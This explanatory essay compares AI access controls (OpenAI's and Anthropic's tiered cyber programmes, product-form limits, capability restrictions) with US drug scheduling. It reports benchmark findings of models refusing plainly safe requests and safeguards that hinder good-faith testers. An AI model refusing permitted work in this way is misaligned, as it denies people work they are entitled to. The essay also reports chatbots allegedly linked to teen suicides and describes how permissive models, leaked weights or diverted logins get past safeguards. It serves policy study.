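# Regulating how AI capabilities reach users, judged by the record of drug control

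## The places where misuse of AI can be stopped, and how drug control works

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or running a fraud. Many of the abilities that make a system useful for harm also make it useful for honest work, so reducing misuse requires choosing where to intervene. One place is the model itself, whose developer can limit what it is able to do or which requests it will carry out. Another is delivery, meaning who gets which abilities, through which channel and in what form of product. A government can also leave the technology mostly open, punish people who do harm with it and strengthen the defences of likely targets. Real policies combine all three approaches, and the dispute is over which to rely on most.

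Drug control has a long record of using the delivery approach. Morphine can treat pain in a hospital or feed an addiction outside it, and American legislators have tried for more than a century to allow medical use while preventing other use. The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 put the legal trade in narcotics under federal oversight and made illicit trafficking a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). How much this history applies to AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

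### One request, from training to harm

A hospital's security team might well ask an AI system for a program that tests whether a flaw in some web-server software would let an outsider take over the machine. Software has more flaws than anyone has time to fix, and a working attack program (an "exploit") shows which ones are urgent. A criminal who wants to lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom needs the same program. The request is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and its wording may not show which one the user has in mind. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make the same point about virology, where a model's detailed knowledge could help a weapon-maker or a vaccine researcher.

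The exploit first becomes possible in training, when a developer runs vast amounts of text and code through the system and adjusts the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Those numbers are the *model weights*, and the finished model's *capability* is what it can do when nothing restrains it. A developer who wants a model that cannot write exploits can try leaving attack code, and articles that explain it, out of the training data. Governments can act even earlier, on chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, which is where Curl and Rozenshtein's map of the industry starts. Measures this early restrict an ability whatever its use, and a model trained without material on how attackers work is probably a worse assistant for the hospital as well.

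Then the developer must decide what to do with the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can log or block those requests. If it posts the weights for anyone to download, it has released an *open-weight model*. Nearly every later control depends on this decision. For example, if the person with the ransom plan is running a private copy, the developer can't close their account or check a log of their requests, because neither exists.

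Suppose the company keeps the weights on its own servers and receives the request. The developer may have trained the model to decline requests of this type, which is called a *refusal*. The company may also run a *classifier*, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Neither removes the capability. Both work mainly from the text, which is identical here, so a strict setting turns away the hospital along with the criminal, and a lax one helps both. Overly strict refusals are a familiar problem. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a benchmark on which models refused plainly safe requests because the wording touched on a sensitive topic.

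To tell the hospital from the criminal, the company needs to know something about who is asking. A *delivery control* is any rule on who gets a capability, through which channel, in what product form or with what promotion. The company could put exploit-writing behind an *access tier*, a level of permission that unlocks more capability for users who give more proof of identity and purpose, as some AI companies already do for security work. *Identity verification* is checking who a customer is before granting access (banks call it "know your customer"). The company then becomes a *gatekeeper* that decides who gets access, much as a doctor or pharmacist does with medicines. Misuse can still happen even if the company judges every applicant correctly. Someone on the hospital's team could pass a login to an outsider. This is *diversion*, a term from drug enforcement for legal supplies that reach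 people with no right to them. Or the blocked criminal could switch to another model or another kind of tool, which is *substitution*.

Delivery also includes how the product is designed. The hospital wants to know whether a server is exposed more than it wants a reusable exploit. A company could sell a tool that tests only machines the customer has shown it controls, and that reports the result without handing over the exploit. Drug regulators would recognise this as a *formulation control*, a change to the product or its packaging that makes misuse harder without removing the active ingredient. Promotion matters too, because a firm undermines its own screening if it advertises exploit-writing to anyone or pays its sales staff by volume of use.

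If all of this fails, the criminal has an exploit but has not yet hurt anyone. The hospital can still install the fix, keep backups and watch for intruders. Where possible, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend protecting potential victims in this way rather than disarming attackers, though they grant that no such protection exists for some threats, such as nuclear weapons. Breaking into a computer is also a crime whatever tool the intruder used. But intruders can be punished only if the police can identify them and a court can reach them, and many are anonymous or abroad. According to research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than its severity does.

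At each later point on this path, more is known about the user's purpose, but less time is left to prevent harm. A developer choosing training data knows nothing about the hospital or the criminal, while a prosecutor knows a good deal about both but acts too late to help the patients. The main advantage of delivery controls is that they act at the earliest point where anybody can ask who wants the capability and why. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that targeted controls need someone who can monitor and evaluate specific uses, which may be difficult at scale, and that they can shift this work to firms with little money or motive to do it.

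### The Controlled Substances Act

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970 to replace nearly all earlier federal drug-control statutes. Its stated aims are to keep useful medicines available and to reduce the damage from improper use, and it pursues them through two sets of rules. Registration rules govern the people and firms who handle controlled drugs lawfully. Trafficking rules make it a crime for anyone, registered or not, to make, supply or possess the drugs outside that system. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the trafficking conviction of a registered doctor who had given out large amounts of methadone after inadequate examinations. Since *Ruan v. United States* (2022), prosecutors of a registered doctor must also prove that the doctor knew the supply was unauthorised or intended it to be.

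The Act covers only drugs that Congress or the responsible agency has placed under control, along with close imitations of them. It exempts alcohol and tobacco by name. In practice, most medicines also fall outside it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that runs the system, estimated in 2010 that controlled drugs made up 10 to 11 per cent of prescriptions. An AI regime built on this pattern would apply to a few capabilities and would not restrict ordinary use.

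Each controlled drug belongs to one of five classes, or *schedules*, which determines how tightly the law restricts it. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 812* ordinarily requires officials to make findings about a drug's potential for abuse, its accepted medical use, and its safety or the dependence it causes before they place it in a schedule. The table lists those findings with example drugs and prescription rules, most of them from StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians.

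| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Examples | Supply to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD | None outside federally approved research |
| II | High | Yes, in some cases with severe restrictions | Severe dependence | Fentanyl, oxycodone | Written or electronic prescription, oral only in emergencies; no refills |
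| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids | Written, electronic or oral prescription; up to five refills in six months |
| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Diazepam, tramadol | Prescription; up to five refills in six months |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Pregabalin, some codeine cough medicines | For a medical purpose only; usually on prescription because of other laws |

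Drugs in Schedules I and II both have a high potential for abuse. Heroin is in Schedule I and fentanyl in Schedule II because American medicine accepts a use for fentanyl but not for heroin, so the sorting depends on benefit as well as danger. The lower schedules are defined by comparison. A drug belongs in Schedule IV if its potential for abuse is low relative to the drugs in Schedule III, and the statute has no absolute scale for measuring a new drug by itself. Anyone who sorts AI capabilities into tiers will probably also have to consider benefit as well as danger, and to rank capabilities against each other without an absolute scale.

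To add a drug to a schedule or move it to another, the DEA must normally first request a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services, which has handed that job to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA weighs factors such as the drug's pharmacology, risk of dependence and danger to public health. Its scientific and medical findings bind the DEA, which may not schedule the drug if the FDA recommends against control. Otherwise the DEA makes its own findings, takes public comments and offers a hearing before the decision becomes final. This can be slow. Litigants told a federal court that petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average. The Act therefore has faster routes. Congress can schedule a drug by statute, and the DEA can put one in Schedule I on 30 days' notice to meet an imminent hazard. That emergency listing lasts two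 years and can be extended for a third.

Chemists can stay ahead of even that by altering a molecule slightly. The Act therefore treats an unapproved substance that closely resembles a Schedule I or II drug in structure or effect as if it were in Schedule I, provided the maker intends it for human consumption. The Act also covers ingredients such as pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illicit laboratories turn into methamphetamine. Most places allow its sale without a prescription, but federal law limits each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, according to StatPearls.

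The form of a product can change its schedule too. The U.S. Code puts the diarrhoea drug diphenoxylate in Schedule II on its own, but in Schedule V in preparations with no more than 2.5 milligrams per dose and a little atropine, which makes large doses unpleasant. Codeine preparations fall in Schedule III or Schedule V according to strength. Since April 2026, marijuana's schedule has also depended on who sells it and under what licence. The Justice Department (2026) announced that marijuana products with FDA approval, or under a state medical licence, would move at once to Schedule III, while a hearing considered whether the rest should leave Schedule I. The acting attorney general relied on a power to meet treaty obligations, which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* lists separately from ordinary rulemaking. By the end of October,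 the DEA had begun approving more than 900 dispensaries, according to *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (Zimmermann, 2026). In November, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on the agency's last filing about the wider change.

A scheduled drug moves through what the DEA describes as a closed system of distribution, in which everyone except the patient must be registered. A manufacturer sells to a distributor, the distributor sells to a pharmacy, and the pharmacy supplies the patient on a practitioner's prescription. Manufacturers and distributors renew their registration every year, and practitioners and pharmacies renew theirs at least every three years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners*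 (2026) reports that DEA staff check a new practitioner's address, state licence and Social Security number, and search one DEA database and two commercial ones for warning signs.

Registrants throughout the supply chain must take inventory every two years and keep records of each controlled substance they make, receive or sell. For drugs in Schedules I and II, the buyer generally must place a written order, with a copy to the DEA, and a national tracking system records both parties' transactions. Registrants must also detect and report suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency. The DEA sets a yearly production quota for each Schedule I and II drug and divides it among manufacturers. For certain opioids, it must estimate how much is diverted to illicit use and reduce the quota accordingly. A prescription is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical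 purpose in the usual course of practice, and the pharmacist who fills it shares the responsibility. Negligent record-keeping usually brings a civil penalty, while trafficking in large quantities of drugs such as heroin can bring ten years to life in prison.

The "closed" system of drug distribution is tighter in its paperwork than in its supervision. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that in April 2025 the DEA had fewer than 700 diversion investigators for over 1.9 million registered medical practitioners, and that it investigated practitioners mostly after complaints or tips. The DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals over three years without staff review.

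Rules on promotion come mainly from a different law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA enforces. A company commits an offence under this law if it sells a "misbranded" drug, and false or misleading advertising is enough to make a drug misbranded. Opioid makers must comply with both this law, which the Congressional Research Service describes as consumer protection, and the Controlled Substances Act, which exists to control distribution.

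### Where the two systems match and where they part

Each of these drug controls has a rough counterpart among the ways of delivering AI.

| Drug control | AI control | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule: the law restricts a drug according to its danger and its medical use | Access tier: a company unlocks more capability for users who prove more about themselves | A federal schedule binds every seller, while AI companies can each draw their own tiers |
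| Closed distribution: registered handlers account for stock until it reaches the patient | Monitored service: the company keeps the weights and logs the requests | A pharmacist loses sight of a pill at the counter, while an AI company can watch each use |
| Formulation: a change to the pill or pack makes misuse harder | Product design: a tool tests only systems the customer controls | A company can redesign software in a day, but someone with the weights can discard the design |
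| Marketing rules: a seller may not mislead doctors or patients about a drug | Promotion: limits on how firms advertise and push risky capabilities | The FDA approves particular medical uses, and AI has no such list to hold an advertisement against |

Some differences between AI and drugs make AI easier to control. Drug regulators have never been able to watch each use, and being able to do so with AI ought to make diversion easier to spot. Three other differences could invalidate the comparison altogether.

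Software can be copied at almost no cost, so a stolen or published set of model weights can serve any number of people for years, and nobody can recall it. A stolen box of oxycodone contains a fixed number of tablets, each usable only once, so a production quota limits the damage that theft can do. Large models do need expensive hardware to run, and a drug recipe also spreads freely once it is out, but the reader of a recipe still has to obtain the ingredients and make every batch. The difference matters mainly once a company no longer holds the only copy of a model.

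A single AI model also has many uses. Officials can schedule oxycodone because it does a small number of things, most of which they understand. But a model that writes exploits can also draft a hospital's letters and translate its leaflets, and a rule that restricted the whole model would block those uses too. Curl and Rozenshtein compare AI to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what it drives. Access tiers therefore have to apply to tasks, and a person or classifier has to recognise the task in each request. Drug law sets different rules for a single substance, such as codeine, based on milligrams, but there is no obvious unit for how much help with an exploit is too much.

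Finally, AI misuse mostly harms people other than the user. The United States recorded 105,007 drug overdose deaths in 2023, and the people who died were the ones who took the drugs. A patient who lies to get oxycodone puts himself at risk, and the doctor who sees him has a chance to notice and offer treatment. The AI company that screens the ransom gang's application never meets the gang's victims. This makes strict controls on AI easier to justify, because they do not protect adults from their own choices. It may also make them harder to run, since applicants are not deterred by fear of injury and have every reason to prepare a good story. The difference is a matter of degree. People resell diverted pills, and some AI harms fall on the user. Curl and Rozenshtein describe lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to the suicides of teenagers who confided in them. The pharmacy is a closer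 model for harms of that kind than for hacking.

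## The case for controlling delivery, and how access tiers work

The case for delivery controls rests on requests like the hospital's, which would read the same if the ransom gang sent them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that "risk isn't defined by the model alone", and that it also depends on the user, the evidence for trusting them, and their level of access.

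A company that ignores those differences has to choose one setting for everybody. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen a strict one for the public. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its generally available models that "block most cyber work". Such restrictions also hinder honest testers, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the friction they have caused for people working in good faith.

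Supporters add that a company that hosts its own model can later reduce a customer's permissions or close the account. It can therefore correct a mistaken decision to grant access, provided it notices the mistake quickly. How quickly it must act depends on the harm. A fraud that takes weeks to set up leaves time to step in, but a user can obtain a working exploit in a single session.

OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and it gave this as a reason to reach defenders first. The same prediction weakens the case for restricting access, because if criminals will soon have comparable models, keeping this one from them achieves little in the long run. Delivery controls can still give defenders a head start, whose value depends on how long it lasts and how they use it.

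### From structured access to tiers

Shevlane (2022) set out the theory in *Structured Access* before these products existed, when AI researchers mostly asked whether to publish a model or withhold it. Shevlane thought this was the wrong question, because a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. A developer can let people use some of a model's capabilities without giving them the file.

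Withholding part of the information works badly for dual-use technology. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. Disclosing more or less would not have limited users to the good uses.

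Shevlane calls the alternative *structured access*, in which users interact with a model under controls but never possess it. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what, either through the software itself, such as training or filters, or through procedures. For instance, a developer who doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could strip medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. They include keeping the weights on guarded servers and capping the number of queries so that nobody can train an imitation on the answers. Vetting is of little use without these controls, because the first approved customer could pass a copy to everyone else.

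OpenAI was already doing some of this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (writing social media posts). Shevlane suggested that developers could also offer different tiers to different kinds of user. He acknowledged the objection that this gives companies power, and proposed that governments could set the rules, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children.

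Structured access offers ways to hold a capability back, but less guidance on who should get it first. *Differential access*, a strategy researchers developed for cybersecurity in 2025, is meant to fill that gap by shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer first assesses what the model can do, then which defenders matter most and can keep the tool secure. The developer promotes low-risk capabilities to everyone, perhaps even as open weights. It gives medium-risk capabilities to identified users, whom it monitors, and limits the most dangerous ones to a select few.

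At every level, the developer is also supposed to help defenders use what they receive. A small water company with no security staff gains nothing from permission to run a model it can't operate. It may do better with a finished product or an outside firm that has access.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) extends access tiers from cybersecurity to all AI and proposes that regulators or a standards body run them. The first tier, for learning, holds deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. In the second, for research and development, registration and monitoring increase with capability. The third holds the most capable systems. Their weights stay private, and only vetted organisations with a recorded purpose may use them.

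To place a system, a regulator would grade it from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the stakes of the field in which it works (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The system's tier is the highest of the four grades:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}

A tutoring program that could also run for days with authority to act on its own would therefore be placed in a higher tier than its classroom purpose suggests. The proposal also caps how widely a system can be accessed, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The cap falls as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, and it may rise with demonstrated safety. The mathematics gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so the regulator would still have to set every threshold.

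Accepted medical use keeps fentanyl out of Schedule I, but under Toh and Jain's rule "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Vetted organisations can still use the third tier, so it is more like Schedule II than Schedule I. A bigger problem is that the rule classifies whole systems rather than tasks, so a model that can write exploits would be in the top tier even when a hospital uses it to write letters. Toh and Jain also concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that tests of dangerous capability are still immature.

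### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The companies have mostly divided access by task instead. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer blocks on security work, and teams that wanted a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The top tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

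OpenAI tied access to identity because it wanted objective criteria that it could increasingly automate, rather than having staff decide case by case who deserved help. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But a company that writes the criteria still indirectly decides who gets access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described such programmes as a new centre of power in the industry.

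Identity is also an imperfect proxy for purpose, because a passport doesn't show what its holder will do with an exploit. But someone who has handed over a passport is much easier to find afterwards. Some of the protection probably comes from this deterrent, which refusing an anonymous user doesn't provide.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed by May. In its example, a user asks for a documented, working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With the default GPT-5.5, either the system flags the chat or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified user of the same model gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

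The user then asks to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified user, and offers to help check systems that the user owns. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack live targets, tries it on a vulnerable test server and breaks in. Its published answer includes no check on who owns the address, so protection at this level has to come mostly from vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. OpenAI chose these examples to explain its design, and they don't show how often each level gets a request wrong.

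OpenAI trained this first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. This is a nearly pure example of controlling delivery, because the main change is in what users are permitted to do. For users with trusted access to GPT-5.5, safeguards still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to use stronger login security, because anyone who stole a login would also gain its owner's permissions.

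### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of users. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans for a general release. A draft announcement accidentally made public had warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

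About 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, joined Project Glasswing at the start. Anthropic added 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The plan was to let these defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals.

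In June, Anthropic said it was still holding the model back because a general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet. Anthropic addressed this by splitting access to the next model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with protections that sent some high-risk cyber and biology requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave trusted users Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the same restrictions on cyber work.

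The head start has had mixed results. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider effort to help defenders. It said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also said that finding flaws had become easier than ever, and that the hard part was now verifying them and doing the work that follows. This is a company's judgement of its own project, though an unflattering one. It suggests that a few months of exclusive access help only to the extent that defenders can repair the flaws they find.

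Meanwhile Anthropic had been running a second, more open scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. At first it had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. In September Anthropic told one approved applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts to allow the uses described in the application (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). In October it replaced the single level with three tiers, which also include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

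| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
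| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security duties | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Login that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team duties, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

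An access key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in, so anyone who steals a key can use the model. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys and also requires login that resists phishing.

Each higher tier requires more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weak points) must also document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug-reporting scheme that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its leader, and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also provides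 offensive security certifications, public work or a redacted test report.

Applicants for Specialized Access must also list what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power station isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need defensive tools.

Anthropic may turn down an applicant for reasons that have little to do with honesty. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment, the risk of diversion, and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members of Glasswing move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

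Even for approved members, all three of Anthropic's tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Members may also get refusals on permitted work while the company adjusts its classifiers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

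To see such activity, Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the analyst firm Forrester, describes the terms for those two models. Anthropic says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, doesn't train models on it and logs every time a person looks at it. But organisations that already had a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with no stored record, which makes it harder for Anthropic to spot misuse spread over many requests.

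These tiers are more like the registration of doctors and pharmacies than the drug schedules. They grade the applicant and the work, and they rely heavily on credentials that other bodies issue. Anthropic checks a tester's certificates much as the DEA checks a doctor's state licence. But a very good security tester may have no certificate, while a doctor can't lawfully practise without a licence.

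### The same method in biology

OpenAI has applied the trusted-access approach to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that it offers to vetted organisations. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Its approval for cyber work doesn't loosen its biology safeguards, so a hospital's network testers don't gain permission to ask about dangerous viruses.

The reasoning from cybersecurity also applies to biology, but one wrong approval could do far more harm there, because nobody can protect a population from a new virus as quickly as a hospital can patch a server. But a biological design, unlike an exploit, has to be made in a laboratory before it can do harm, which allows another check. Shevlane points to laboratories that print DNA to order, which need to screen orders before filling them.

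### Controls on the form of the product

Vetting people is slow, and most organisations that need protection will never apply. A company can reach them by changing what it sells. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. If the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, the risk is much lower.

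In Claude Security, a code-scanning service for Anthropic's business customers, the customer chooses a body of code and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. The customer receives a list of flaws, each with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit at any point. Anyone who wants interactive help with a repair uses whichever model they already have permission to use, and a person must approve every patch.

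Anthropic offers no figures for how much this lowers the risk. The argument is plausible for exploitation, because turning a flaw into a reliable attack often takes many attempts, and the customer can't direct any of them. It is weaker for discovery, because a report of a serious flaw in widely used open-source software is also useful to an attacker while other people are still running the flawed version. Anthropic says the service is for scanning code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository.

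Anthropic distinguishes three forms of service for firms that want to build on its models. In a *managed service*, the firm's staff operate the model and give the customer a finished, reviewed result. In a *constrained product*, the customer uses software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Everything else is an *unconstrained product*, including any tool that lets the customer write prompts. The restriction on raw output matters because a customer who can read and respond to whatever the model writes nearly has direct access to the model.

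Monitoring also depends on the channel. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out models from several developers, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic for now limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a retention exemption. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on use without data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it may not see who the user is or what the request is for. The closed system for drugs similarly shuts out unregistered middlemen.

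A developer can also limit tools and quantities. At OpenAI's middle access level, the model would write an exploit but would not aim it at a live address. Shevlane suggested quotas on queries, which resemble the federal limits on how much pseudoephedrine one person can buy. Anthropic's caps in the higher tiers limit the number of people, not the number of requests. Its usage limits for Mythos on subscription plans are the same as for Fable, the public model, so they don't look like a safety measure. Not using request limits for safety may be sensible, because an honest tester might send thousands of requests in a day while a criminal needs only one good answer.

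### A small testing firm applies

Local businesses pay a hypothetical eight-person firm to try to break into their networks. The firm is two years old, and three of its testers hold certificates in offensive security. It has no formal accreditation, and nobody has credited it with discovering a published flaw.

The firm needs Red Team Access, because Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing. Only organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan or its Console, the service for developers, can apply for Red Team Access, so a Team subscription isn't enough. The owner, who administers the account, applies once for the whole firm from an email address on the company's own domain. The owner proves their identity, gives the firm's registration details and describes its work. The firm must also attest to the tier's security duties, which for a business of eight could mean buying company devices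 and paying for background checks.

Next comes evidence of competence. A testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or credit for a recently published flaw. This firm has none of them, so it takes the route for smaller firms and has to supply everything on a longer list:

- a business registration at least one year old
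- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A firm founded last spring would fail on the first item, and a tester working alone would fail on the third, however skilled or honest they were. A separate problem is how easily a fraudster could assemble the same papers.

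Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. If Anthropic turns the firm down for Red Team Access, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

If Anthropic approves the application, the owner sets up a separate workspace on the Console, turns off access keys and adds the testers. The firm may add only people on the team named in its application, so it can't bring in a freelancer for a busy month. Every administrator takes one of the 75 places. A firm of eight is well under 75, but a larger firm that exceeded the limit would lose access in all its workspaces until it was back within it.

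The firm still can't use the model for its clients. Approval covers work on its own code and systems, plus independent research such as looking for bugs under a public reward scheme. Testing somebody else's network for money is external use, which needs a second application. The owner must describe the service, who operates the model and what the client receives, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. A decision on a managed service takes about a week. If the firm starts work for clients before then, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

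After the second approval, the firm's testers can run the model against a client's systems and give the client a report they have reviewed. The client may not write prompts or read the model's raw output. The firm must test whether a client's website would survive a denial-of-service attack without using the model, because every tier bans that use. A contract to attack a power grid's control systems would require Specialized Access.

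The firm also can't build its new permission into software it sells. Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products only with Defense Access and data retention, so a scanner that wrote and launched exploits for paying customers would not qualify. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for any product that lets customers prompt the model. If the firm later adds another managed service, it must apply again.

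## The case for controlling the capability itself

Every approval in a tiered scheme gives someone a working capability. If one of the small testing firm's eight staff sells an exploit on the side, the checks the firm passed no longer help. The main rival proposal is to restrict the model itself so that nobody, or almost nobody, can get the dangerous help from it.

Supporters of controlling a capability itself start from the size of the harm it could cause. A court can jail a fraudster and order repayment, but it can't undo an epidemic, and the threat of prison may not deter someone willing to start one. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of nuclear weapons. Governments try to limit who has them because defending against them is difficult and threatening retaliation risks escalation.

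Removing a capability from a model also keeps customers from passing it on to others. A company whose models can't write exploits can't approve the wrong applicant for that capability. If the removal is durable, it still works after the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, when delivery controls no longer work.

Developers would also be easier to supervise than users. The DEA has too few investigators to watch every doctor closely, and AI users far outnumber doctors. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspectors could look closely at each one. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of somebody using a system for a cyberattack or a bioweapon depends on how well its developers have built and tested their safeguards. The argument for supervising developers gets weaker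 as more of them, including those that publish their weights, catch up.

### Anderljung and Hazell's test

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when measures at later stages are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They count identity checks and structured access as capability restrictions, along with changes to the model, so their test applies to both sides of this dispute.

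They accept that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good uses, which they call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. To estimate it, they multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

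The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. (At one point the paper defines targetedness in words as the reverse of this fraction, but only the formula fits the argument.)

A result above 1 shows only that a restriction is better than nothing. Net gain matters more for choosing between two restrictions. The example below uses invented numbers, with the total value of honest use set at 100 in each case. It compares blocking everyone with a screening scheme that stops 90 per cent of misuse and 5 per cent of honest use.

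| Case | Total harm from misuse | Harm prevented | Honest value lost | Ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits, block everyone | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | −80 |
| Exploits, screen users | 20 | 18 | 5 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Virus design, block everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Virus design, screen users | 10,000 | 9,000 | 5 | 1,800 | 8,995 |

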